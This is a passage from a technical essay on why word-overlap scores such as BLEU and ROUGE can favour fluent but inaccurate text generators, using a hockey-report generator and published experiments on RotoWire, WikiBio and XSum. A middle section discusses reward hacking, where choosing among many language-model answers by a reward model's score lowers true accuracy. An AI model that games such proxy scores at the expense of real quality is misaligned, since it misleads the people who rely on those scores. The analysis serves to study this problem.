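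The hockey generator often left Finnish case endings off names. In the published article about the Blues game, the scorer appears as "Luttisen", the genitive of Luttinen. A generator that writes "Luttinen" there names the right player but makes a small grammatical mistake. BLEU counts whole words, so it scores this the same as naming the wrong player, and a developer who watches only BLEU can't tell the two mistakes apart.

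Stock phrases are the easiest way to raise a BLEU score. The phrase "in the first period" contains ten n-grams, and a generator can produce it correctly even if it names the wrong scorer. Game reports are full of such phrases. A network that has learned journalists' favourite wordings will get many long matches, and it may lose few by comparison through wrong names.

The same can happen across a whole validation set. Imagine a set in which every reference has the form of the Luttinen sentence. Generator A always names the right scorer, but in every fifth sentence it writes "edged" where the journalist wrote "put". Generator B names the wrong scorer in every fifth sentence but otherwise copies the journalist's wording exactly. With the counts totalled over the whole set, A gets a BLEU of 0.97 and B gets 0.98, so a developer who selects by BLEU would keep B.

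If two outputs differ only in a name and the reference is correct, the one with the wrong name still gets the lower score. A less accurate model can therefore score higher only if it gains more elsewhere than it loses through its mistakes.

Whether a false sentence scores higher than a true one depends on the exact wording. In a 2018 blog post, Reiter discussed a system that described a coffee shop called Cotto as a pub. He supposed that the reference was "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers." He expected the false "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" to score higher than the acceptable "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers", but the true version wins narrowly, by 0.48 to 0.44, if full stops count as tokens. The false sentence is so short that one wrong word spoils four of its five four-token sequences, and it also incurs a small brevity penalty. Reiter's general point holds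 if the example is changed slightly. If the system had called Cotto a "flower shop", the false sentence would have scored 0.60, above the true version's 0.48.

Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fluency* by altering reference reports on spine scans and measuring how far automatic scores fell. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BLEU by 14.2%, and superficial changes to the structure by 12.6%. Reversing a diagnosis by adding or removing a negation lowered it by only 6.6%, and naming the wrong vertebrae by 5.3%.

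These figures fit the arithmetic above, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Palau and colleagues don't state which score the last two figures are for, and their chart shows BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words. Substituting synonyms also lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, as much as reversing a diagnosis did. The harmless changes may also have altered more words per report. One of the supposed synonyms, "disc protrusion" for "disc bulge", isn't harmless, because radiologists class a protrusion as a herniation and a bulge as something milder.

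*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports more mixed results. Every automatic score it tested, including BLEU, was higher for a reasonable translation than for a clearly incorrect one. The scores were weak at detecting wrong tenses and modern meanings given to ancient words, but nearly all of them tolerated acceptable variations in wording. Automatic scores therefore do not always penalize harmless rewording, and the size of any penalty depends on the score and on how much the wording changes.

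### When the reference contains more than the record

So far the reference has contained only facts from the record, but references often also contain information that nobody could infer from the input, such as the journalists' slapshots and interviews. This is called reference divergence.

Many reference sentences in WikiBio, a widely used dataset, contain facts that are missing from their tables. Its makers automatically paired 728,321 fact tables from Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of each article. One table lists Kian Emadi's name, sport, team and years as a professional. The matching sentence also gives a date of birth and calls Emadi British, but neither fact is in the table.

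In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) had annotators check 300 WikiBio tables and their references. The annotators rated 98.7% of the references as fluent or mostly fluent but only 32.0% as fully factual, meaning that the table supported everything in them. A single unsupported detail was enough to rule out that rating, so most of the wording in the other references could still be sound. The team's automatic labels, which were right for 87.5% of words in a human check, marked about 24% of the words as unsupported by the tables.

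An earlier paper, *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019), reported nearly the same result. Three crowdworkers judged each reference, and the majority found extra information in 62% of them. The workers often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer from a table, so neither figure is exact, but two teams with different annotators put the share at around two thirds.

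Divergence changes which sentences BLEU scores highly. Suppose the journalist saw the goal and wrote, "Luttinen put Blues ahead 1–0 with a slapshot in the first period at 14.56 ." The record contains no information about the shot. A generator that sticks to the record produces the earlier 12-token sentence, which doesn't mention the shot. Another generator has learned that journalists often describe the shot, so it guesses what kind it was.

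| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No mention of the shot | 0.65 |
| "with a slapshot" (lucky guess) | 1.00 |
| "with a backhand" (wrong guess) | 0.80 |

A sentence with a wrong guess still scores higher than one that omits the detail, because the words "with a" and the sequences around them match the reference. The guess also makes the output as long as the reference, whereas the brevity penalty lowers the shorter sentence's score by 22%.

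Guessing raises the score only if the references mention such details often enough. If the journalist didn't describe the shot, the guesser drops to 0.65 and the careful generator gets a perfect score. Across a set of such sentences, a generator that always guesses right gains from guessing once about half of the references describe the shot, while one that always guesses wrong needs roughly 70%. Real generators would fall between the two, since many details are partly predictable. A network can't work out Emadi's birthday from the table, but it might guess the nationality from the team.

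Dhingra and colleagues constructed a similar example from WikiBio. The reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the source table doesn't name a band. An output that calls him a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79. One that stops at "was a drummer" scores 0.71, and one that adds "from Seattle, Washington", which the table supports, scores 0.73. The false sentence scores highest because it is structured like the reference.

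Both examples are constructed, but an experiment by Rebuffel and colleagues shows that a real network's BLEU score can fall when it learns to leave out unsupported words. They trained a standard network on WikiBio twice, once on the original references and once after deleting the words that their labels marked as unsupported. The deletions reduced the share of unsupported words in the output from 4.20% to 0.74%, but they also reduced BLEU from 41.8 to 34.7.

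Much of that loss probably came from length. The average output shrank from 13.8 words to 12.0, while the average reference had 19.2. With these averages, the brevity penalty is 0.68 before the deletions and 0.55 after them. This change alone would lower a score of 41.8 to about 34, close to what the team measured. The second network's lower BLEU was partly deserved, because it had learned from references with words deleted and wrote some broken sentences. Still, a developer choosing between the two by BLEU would have picked the first network, whose output had more than five times the share of unsupported words.

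The BLEU search for the hockey generator seems to have used the edited texts. If it did, divergence is probably not the main cause of the generator's mistakes. BLEU's small penalty for a wrong name and its reward for stock phrases are likelier causes.

BLEU can also mislead when the references are accurate. Dhingra and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare texts from 13 settings of one network, then checked how well BLEU agreed with the workers' preferences. Among these similar models, agreement was worst when the researchers used only references that the tables fully supported. Those references tended to leave out much of what was in the tables, so BLEU penalised models for adding correct facts that the workers liked. Dhingra and colleagues therefore designed PARENT, a score that compares the output with the table as well as the reference.

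References can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined human translations used as references in a series of translation contests between 2022 and 2024. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the languages. A system that translates such a segment correctly loses matches with the reference.

Kim and colleagues also tested chrF, which counts matching sequences of letters, on one set of English–German translations. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.14 where the reference had no marked errors and −0.16 where it had some. This result is hard to interpret because the comparison covers only translations in which annotators had found no errors, which leaves the ratings little room to vary.

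### What several references repair

The obvious way to avoid penalising harmless rewording is to collect several references for each input. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), who introduced the score in *BLEU*, recognised that a single sentence can be scored unfairly. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses matches if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected these effects to cancel out over a large set of texts by translators with different styles.

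Extra references help with paraphrases. For example, a second reference for the Luttinen goal could be "Luttinen scored the opening goal for Blues at 14.56 ." An n-gram then counts if it occurs in either reference. The fully rephrased sentence now matches on 13 of 16 tokens, 10 of 15 pairs, 7 of 14 triples and 5 of 13 quadruples, which raises its score from 0.20 to 0.57.

The sentence that credits Sailio still scores 0.90 because it matches the first reference almost word for word, and the second reference does not lower its score for the mistake. The true paraphrase would need a reference with very similar wording to score higher.

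Adding a reference can even raise the false sentence's score. Suppose a third writer correctly mentions the assist: "Sailio set up the opening goal ." Now that "Sailio" occurs in a reference, all 12 single tokens of the false sentence match, and its score rises to 0.92. BLEU doesn't check that matching words come from the same reference or belong together. Callison-Burch and colleagues noticed the same problem in translation, where an output can earn points for both "carry" and "take" when different references use them to translate one word. They warned that such accidental matches become more likely as the number of references grows.

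Papineni and colleagues also found that one reference per sentence may be enough to rank systems. When they cut their test set from four references to one, chosen at random for each news story, their five systems stayed in the same order. But those five were two human translators and three machine systems, and most of the gaps between them were large. The settings in a hyperparameter search are usually much closer together. Random differences in style may cancel out among them too, but a steady preference for stock phrases will not, because it helps the same candidate in every text.

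Whether extra references reduce divergence depends on who writes them. Three journalists who watched the match could all mention the slapshot, making a system that guesses it even more likely to gain BLEU points, whereas people who saw only the record would have no reason to mention it. Dhingra and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of nine systems on WebNLG, a dataset in which people wrote up to three references per input from short lists of facts. The correlation was 0.86 for grammar, 0.81 for fluency and 0.78 for how well the text agreed with the facts. So BLEU was a fairly good guide to content when the references were clean and the systems differed widely, though it was a better guide to grammar.

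## When does picking the highest score lower accuracy?

Developers use BLEU to choose between models rather than single sentences, so the effect on accuracy depends on how BLEU and accuracy correlate across the candidate models. The highest-scoring model may be less accurate than its score suggests but still more accurate than most of its rivals, or it may be less accurate than a model picked at random. People often attribute both outcomes to Goodhart's law, but only the second would explain what the Turku team noticed.

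### Why the winner's score is partly luck

The winner of a large comparison has usually been lucky with its validation examples. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

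Picking the highest score does no harm in this example, because the other two options are also worth nothing. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, and this pattern still held.

If the candidates really differ, picking the highest score usually brings a real gain. Suppose the true BLEU scores of ten settings have a standard deviation of 1 point, where "true" means the score on an unlimited supply of similar games. Luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points to each validation score. If both are normally distributed, the setting with the highest validation score will on average be 1.7 points above the pool's mean on the validation set and 1.4 points above it on new games, which is 80% of the apparent gain.

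A long search can lower accuracy even when the validation score measures the right thing. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a program that sorts points into two classes, repeating the process on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The estimated error that guided the search fell throughout, but the average error on new data fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had begun to fit chance patterns in the 64 examples.

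Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of the program on 13 standard datasets, one with a single scaling setting and one with a separate setting for each input variable. The flexible version could always have matched the simple one by making all its settings equal, yet it was significantly better on only one dataset. On a heart dataset, it looked better during tuning but got 22.8% of new cases wrong, against 16.7% for the simple version. Cawley and Talbot expect the problem to be worst with little data and many hyperparameters. The hockey team had about 213 validation games and an unknown number of hyperparameters, so it is hard to tell how much the problem affected its results.

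More recent evidence suggests that such damage is uncommon. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. In about 60% of runs, no setting selected earlier in the search did better on test data than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares leave out the many runs in which tuning barely improved the test results. The collections differed a lot, and in two of them more than half of the runs ended on a worse setting than one selected earlier.

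In all of these studies, the validation score estimated the same quantity that the researchers later measured on new data, so more validation data would have helped. More data doesn't help when the score measures something other than that quantity.

### The trade-off has to outweigh BLEU's weight on accuracy

A simple model shows when choosing by BLEU makes the text less accurate. Let $F$ be the fluency of a candidate model and $A$ its accuracy, say the percentage of its sentences without a factual error. Let $\varepsilon$ be luck that is unrelated to both. Then treat BLEU as a weighted sum:

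$$\text{BLEU} = w_F F + w_A A + \varepsilon$$

The weight $w_A$ is the number of points BLEU gains when accuracy rises by one point and fluency stays the same. A weighted sum is a reasonable approximation of the real BLEU formula for models that don't differ too much. Both weights are positive, since a wrong name reduces the number of matches in a sentence. $F$ can also stand for anything else that raises BLEU, such as stock phrases.

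Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across the pool. It is negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Taking the covariance of both sides with $A$ gives

$$\text{Cov}(\text{BLEU}, A) = w_F\,\text{Cov}(F, A) + w_A\,\text{Var}(A).$$

The luck drops out because it is unrelated to accuracy. The last term is positive whenever the models differ in accuracy at all. The total can therefore be negative only if the more fluent models tend to be less accurate, and by enough to outweigh that term. Writing $r$ for the correlation between fluency and accuracy, and $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_A$ for their standard deviations, the condition is

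$$r < -\frac{w_A\,\sigma_A}{w_F\,\sigma_F}.$$

Suppose BLEU gives fluency a weight of 0.8 and accuracy a weight of 0.2, and the two have equal standard deviations across models. Picking the highest score then tends to lower accuracy only if the correlation $r$ between fluency and accuracy is below −0.25. At −0.1, higher-scoring models would still be slightly more accurate on average, while at −0.6 they would be less accurate.

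The threshold also depends on how much the candidates vary in fluency relative to accuracy. If fluency varies half as much as accuracy, $r$ has to be below −0.5. If it varies only a fifth as much, no trade-off is strong enough to lower accuracy, because a correlation can't go below −1. Choosing by BLEU may therefore be less risky among similarly fluent candidates, unless they differ in something else that raises BLEU.

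We can't tell from BLEU's formula whether a pool of models has a trade-off between grammar and factual accuracy. In the hockey generator, a setting that makes the network copy less might improve the grammar by leaving fewer names without their Finnish endings, but it might also make the network guess more surnames from its vocabulary. Other settings affect both qualities in the same direction, such as a learning rate so high that it ruins both. So grammar and accuracy can be positively correlated across a pool with many failed models, but negatively correlated among the few good models that could score highest. In translation, researchers have proved that accuracy and naturalness must trade off beyond a certain point.

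### What a longer search costs

The covariance gives only the direction of the effect. To estimate its size, assume that BLEU and accuracy are jointly normal across the pool, meaning that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line with random scatter around it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between BLEU and accuracy. A model whose BLEU is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected accuracy that is $\rho\,\sigma_A z$ above the mean. For the best of $n$ candidates, $z$ averages $m(n)$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. So the expected change in accuracy, compared with picking a model at random, is

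$$\rho \cdot \sigma_A \cdot m(n).$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the same two steps to analyse picking the best of several answers from a language model.

This example assumes $\rho = -0.3$ and a standard deviation in accuracy of 4 percentage points. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce this $\rho$ if $r$ were −0.6 and luck made up about 44% of the variance in BLEU.

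| Candidates | $m(n)$ | Expected change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −3.9 |

Almost half of the accuracy loss in this table comes from the first ten candidates, because $m(n)$ grows more and more slowly. Fluency also improves. If its standard deviation is also 4 points, the highest-scoring of ten models is on average 4.5 points more fluent than a random one. The Turku team also described more fluent text with more mistakes, but this match doesn't prove that the same mechanism caused their result.

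These are averages over many searches. In a single search, the winner would be more accurate than the pool's average about a third of the time with ten candidates, and a little over a fifth of the time with 100. One winner's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the correlation, and a developer needs to look at several models from the pool.

When the score favours inaccurate models, luck limits the loss of accuracy by making the choice more random, which pulls $\rho$ towards zero. A larger validation set, the usual remedy for overrated winners, reduces the role of luck and so makes the loss worse. Without any luck, $\rho$ in this example would be −0.40, and the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would lose 4.0 points instead of 3.0.

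The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one pool. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble each other, so ten of them offer less choice than ten separate models. In a search with RBFOpt, later candidates depend on which earlier ones scored well. The loss in accuracy from such a search could be larger or smaller than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that the relationship between BLEU and accuracy is the same throughout the pool. This assumption matters more in a long search, because the result depends on the few candidates with the highest scores.

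### When the relationship changes near the top

If the relationship is a straight line, choosing by the score either helps at every pool size or hurts at every pool size. But Yu and colleagues found that it helped at first and hurt later. They had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each problem in a school mathematics set, then kept the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

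Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when this can happen. Line up all possible candidates by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of the candidates at position $u$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the weight on each position. With one candidate, all positions count equally, but with 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1%. The outcome of a long search therefore depends on whether quality rises or falls among the highest-scoring candidates, which can be hard to predict from the correlation over the whole pool. The selected candidate's quality can decline as $n$ grows only if $Q$ declines somewhere. In the pool with many failed models, $Q$ would rise over the failures and might fall among the good ones. If so, a short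 search would improve accuracy, but a long one would reduce it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had concluded that true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. The patterns they allow include an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. Gui and colleagues' result is looser, since it allows true quality to turn as many times as $Q$ does. It is safer to rely on, because nothing guarantees that $Q$ turns only once.

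Errors in the score can also cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. Gui and colleagues analysed a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, with quality confined to a fixed range. With normally distributed errors, more candidates always help. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, the improvement levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge values turn up regularly, quality eventually falls back to the pool's average as candidates are added, because the top score almost always comes from a huge error rather than high quality.

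None of these independent errors makes the winner worse than a random pick, but errors that are largest for the worst candidates can, even when they are normally distributed. The scores of bad candidates then vary so widely that some of them rank highest. In one such simulation, a long search reduced quality even though the score's rank accuracy, which measures how reliably it puts the better candidate first, was 83%. The covariance condition would miss this case because score and quality have a positive covariance over the whole pool.

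In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. They found only a very weak effect when errors were independent and normally distributed. The strong version appeared when errors followed a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this distinction to choosing among trained models. As the search continues, the selected models are increasingly those with a large gap between score and goal.

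A trade-off between fluency and accuracy is a more plausible explanation for the hockey result than heavy tails, which seem unlikely. BLEU pools its counts over the whole validation set, so random variation in the score should be close to normally distributed, and the score can't go above 100.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They proved that, for normally distributed quantities, the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the gap between measure and goal. If BLEU and accuracy have a negative covariance, no rescaling of BLEU can meet this requirement, so their theorem is consistent with the covariance condition.

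An imperfect score doesn't have to do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate, which still ranks them perfectly. Gui and colleagues also found few harmful cases in real data. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. Three of those six did harm as soon as there was any choice, and the worst lost 17 percentage points. These figures come from choosing among answers to one question, so they don't show how often BLEU does harm when developers choose among settings.

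### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects. The optimiser's curse is regressional because selecting for a high measure also selects for a large error in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, so the method works to a degree, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

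One of Manheim and Garrabrant's models is much like the weighted sum above, with a measure that depends on the goal, another factor $X$ and noise. If $X$ is fluency, the measure corresponds to BLEU. But they treat $X$ as additional noise, which makes the highest-scoring output more overrated without making it worse than average. BLEU becomes harmful only if $X$ also trades off against the goal.

Extremal effects occur when selecting for high BLEU leads to a range of scores where the earlier relationship between BLEU and accuracy no longer holds. For example, accuracy may rise with BLEU among failed models but fall with it among good ones. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes it as harder to anticipate than a regressional effect. A developer who has seen only the first few models of a search would have little reason to expect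 the change.

A causal effect occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and choosing by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. BLEU's brevity penalty could lead to a similar problem. A developer who notices that short reports lose points might force the generator to write longer ones. If the record contains nothing more to report, the generator has to repeat itself or invent something.

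Adversarial effects require another party with its own aims, which a hyperparameter search doesn't have.

If BLEU caused the harm in the hockey case, it could therefore be through a trade-off that runs through the whole pool, so that even a short search lowers accuracy. It could also be an extremal effect confined to the highest-scoring candidates, in which case a developer could gain something by stopping early. The Turku team's few sentences aren't enough to tell which it was.

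### Why agreement across systems is not enough

BLEU's defenders can point to studies in which it agreed fairly well with human judgement across whole systems, such as the comparison of nine WebNLG systems. Such agreement is little guide to the settings of one system. Here are three invented systems with three settings each:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | BLEU 8, accuracy 63% | BLEU 10, accuracy 60% | BLEU 12, accuracy 57% |
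| Average system | BLEU 18, accuracy 78% | BLEU 20, accuracy 75% | BLEU 22, accuracy 72% |
| Strong system | BLEU 28, accuracy 93% | BLEU 30, accuracy 90% | BLEU 32, accuracy 87% |

BLEU and accuracy have a correlation of 0.92 across all nine models, but −1 within each system. A developer who picks the model with the highest BLEU of the nine gets an accuracy of 87%, well above the average of 75%. But a developer who uses BLEU only to tune the strong system gets the least accurate of its three settings.

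The overall correlation is high because the things that raise BLEU often raise accuracy too. A network with more training data, for instance, may write better sentences and get more names right. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored shared cause. In their model, the measure and the goal both depend on a third quantity and are uncorrelated once that quantity is fixed. Tuning one network on one corpus holds much of the shared cause fixed. The remaining differences in BLEU may be unrelated to accuracy, in which case choosing by BLEU doesn't change accuracy on average, or higher BLEU may come with lower accuracy, as in the table.

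In real systems, settings of one network can also differ in overall quality. Training for too few steps, for example, lowers both BLEU and accuracy. The correlation between the two within one system could therefore still be positive, but weaker than the one across systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, gives the general rule that a proxy needs to be validated under the kind of selection it will guide. For a text generator, this means counting factual mistakes in the outputs of several models from the same search, including those with BLEU scores near the top.

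## Do higher-scoring summaries and reports contain more mistakes?

Several teams have published both word-overlap scores and some measure of accuracy for the same set of models. In some sets the two rise together, and in others the model with the highest BLEU or ROUGE score is among the least accurate. Most of these comparisons are between different network designs. The few that compare settings of one network, as in the hockey case, deserve the most weight.

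### Basketball reports

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017), the study that Kanerva's team cited, introduced RotoWire, a corpus of about 4,900 professionally written reports on NBA games. The reports average 337 words, and each comes with 628 statistics. To measure accuracy, Wiseman's team wrote a program that extracts statements such as "the Heat scored 95 points" from a generated report and checks them against the game's statistics.

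They compared a template system with four neural networks. The template states the result, lists the statistics of the six top scorers in one sentence each, and closes with a sentence about the teams' next games. All four networks can copy numbers from the statistics. Two of them also had an extra "reconstruction" goal in training, which rewards a network if its internal state allows the original records to be recovered. These are the results on the development set, the team's validation set:

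| System | Correct statements, beam size 1 | BLEU, beam size 1 | Correct statements, beam size 5 | BLEU, beam size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Copy | 47.55% | 10.41 | 47.00% | 10.23 |
| Joint Copy with reconstruction | 57.81% | 10.00 | 62.11% | 10.85 |
| The same with an added penalty term | 60.69% | 12.78 | 57.51% | 12.04 |
| Conditional Copy | 68.94% | 13.31 | 71.07% | 14.46 |
| Template (no beam) | 99.35% | 6.87 | – | – |

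The template has less than half the BLEU of the best network, but nearly all the statements extracted from its reports are correct. A developer who chose between the two by BLEU would pick the network, even though 29% of its extracted statements were marked wrong. Part of that 29% comes from mistakes by the extraction program, since only 92% of the statements extracted from human-written reports were marked correct.

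The template's low BLEU is partly justified. Its reports read like lists, with about 50 extractable statements each, compared with 13 in a human-written report. The 99.35% figure also slightly overstates the template's accuracy. Its closing sentence names the same two opponents after every game, but the extraction program looks for statistics and doesn't count this as an error.

Across the eight neural results in the table, the correlation between BLEU and the share of correct statements is 0.82. Adding just one more system, the template, changes it to −0.33. Whether higher BLEU goes with higher accuracy on RotoWire therefore depends on which systems are compared.

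Developers tune beam size, so its effect is close to what the Turku team was looking at. Raising it from 1 to 5 moved BLEU and accuracy in the same direction in all four networks, up in two and down in two. This counts against the Turku pattern, although beam size is only one setting and has no effect on training. But adding reconstruction to Joint Copy's training goal, with a beam size of 1, raised the share of correct statements by ten percentage points and lowered BLEU by 0.41.

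Wiseman and colleagues also had people count the facts in sentences from 20 games. At beam size 1, sentences from Conditional Copy, which had the highest BLEU, contradicted the statistics 1.48 times on average. The network with the added penalty term had a slightly lower BLEU and only 1.16 contradictions per sentence. But Conditional Copy also stated more correct facts, 3.05 per sentence against 2.43, so about a third of each system's facts were wrong. A reader who notices only the mistakes could easily conclude that Conditional Copy is less reliable, and the Turku team may have been misled in the same way.

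### Biographies from Wikipedia tables

On WikiBio, the model with the best BLEU was clearly not the most accurate. Rebuffel and colleagues compared the two networks they had trained on original and filtered references with others, including another team's hierarchical network and their own "multi-branch" network, which learns supported and unsupported wording in separate parts. Annotators rated 300 texts from each of three networks.

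| Network | BLEU | Unsupported words | Rated fully factual | Rated fluent or mostly fluent | Table entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 45.1 | 10.1% | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| Standard | 41.8 | 4.2% | – | – | – |
| Multi-branch | 41.6 | 1.4% | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |
| Multi-branch without labels | 35.2 | 8.0% | – | – | – |
| Standard, filtered references | 34.7 | 0.7% | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |

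One table lists Wayne R. Dynes as a professor, historian and encyclopedist. The hierarchical network's output described him as a professor of history at the University of Texas at Austin, which is not in the table. The output from the network with filtered references was only that he "is a professor". That matches the table but omits most of it. This network also had the lowest ratings for fluency and coverage, so some developers would reasonably prefer a different one.

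The table also has two results that don't fit a simple trade-off between BLEU and accuracy. The multi-branch network had almost the same BLEU as the standard one but a third as many unsupported words, so a better design can remove mistakes with almost no loss in BLEU. The version without labels had a low BLEU and many unsupported words, so a low score doesn't guarantee few mistakes.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the hockey case, because it varies the settings of a single trained network. The multi-branch network has one part for supported content, one for unsupported content and one for fluency. After training, the developer decides how much weight each part gets. Rebuffel and colleagues tried ten combinations on the validation set. In the first four, fluency had a weight of 0.5:

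| Weight on supported content | Weight on unsupported content | BLEU | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 80.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 42.7 | 73.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 53.9% |

PARENT precision is roughly the share of the output's word sequences that the table or the reference supports. Among the three settings with the highest BLEU, precision fell as BLEU rose. A developer who selected by BLEU would have chosen the third setting and lost seven percentage points of precision.

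Across all ten settings, however, BLEU and precision have a positive correlation of 0.48, because several of the other settings produced garbled text that did badly on both. This is an example of an extremal Goodhart effect. The team built these weights to control how much unsupported content gets through, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary hyperparameters such as dropout or the learning rate.

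The team repeated the comparison on ToTTo, a dataset in which each text describes a few selected cells of a Wikipedia table. They trained the networks on the original Wikipedia sentences, which often contain information that isn't in the table. The standard network had the highest BLEU of the four they tested (21.3), but annotators rated only 20.6% of its texts fully factual. The multi-branch network had a BLEU of 18.4, and annotators rated 55.9% of its texts fully factual. They also rated 50.0% of its texts fully fluent, against 26.5% for the standard network. The network with the higher BLEU was therefore worse in both respects, so a trade-off between fluency and accuracy cannot explain the result. Judging by the percentages, annotators probably saw only about 34 texts per network, but such a large difference in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

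### News summaries and noisy training data

An experiment on news summaries shows how the training texts can make ROUGE and accuracy diverge. The XSum dataset pairs each BBC article with its one-sentence introduction, which serves as the reference summary. These introductions often contain names and numbers that don't appear in the rest of the article.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Cao, Dong and Cheung split the training pairs into about 50,000 "clean" pairs, in which every name, date and number in the summary also occurred in the article, and about 150,000 "noisy" pairs, in which at least one did not. They then trained the language model BART on sets of 50,000 pairs with different shares of noisy ones. As the share rose, ROUGE went up and the proportion of factual names and numbers went down. A second model,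 PEGASUS, showed the same trend. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of training data cannot explain the result.

Reference divergence probably explains this, since the test references also contain outside information. Cao and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the names and numbers added by the BART model trained only on noisy pairs were true. Of the additions judged true, 50.5% also appeared in the reference summary, compared with 12.7% of those judged false, so correct guesses raised ROUGE.

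"Factual" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere. If an article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him Jean-Claude Juncker, President of the European Commission, the addition counts as factual because it is true. All the models would look worse under the stricter definition of a factual error. The classifier that made these judgments agreed with human labels for 91% of names and numbers in a test on BART summaries. It may be less reliable for other models.

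The team also compared ways of training BART on the full dataset:

| Training method | ROUGE-1 | Factual names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a factuality penalty | 45.8 | 82.8% |
| Standard training | 45.1 | 82.8% |
| Small penalty for non-factual names and numbers | 44.6 | 90.1% |
| Dropping 30% of the training data as suspect | 44.1 | 83.9% |
| Penalty based on an older detection method | 43.2 | 87.4% |
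| Large penalty for non-factual names and numbers | 43.0 | 92.5% |
| Dropping 70% of the training data as suspect | 42.7 | 84.1% |

Choosing the model with the highest ROUGE score would mean choosing one of the two least factual models. Compared with standard training, the small penalty lowered ROUGE by only half a point and raised the share of names and numbers that were factual by 7.3 percentage points. A developer who chooses between models based on half a point of ROUGE could therefore reject a large improvement. But lowering ROUGE does not improve accuracy by itself. Dropping 70% of the data gave the lowest ROUGE in the table and hardly any more factual content than standard training.

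This comparison used the same classifier to penalise the models and to measure the result, so the penalised models may have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. Other measures also improved, but by less. With the large penalty, the share of generated names and numbers that were not in the article fell from 42.0% to 32.8%, and a separate factual consistency score rose from 34.6 to 40.8.

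### Language models in 2026

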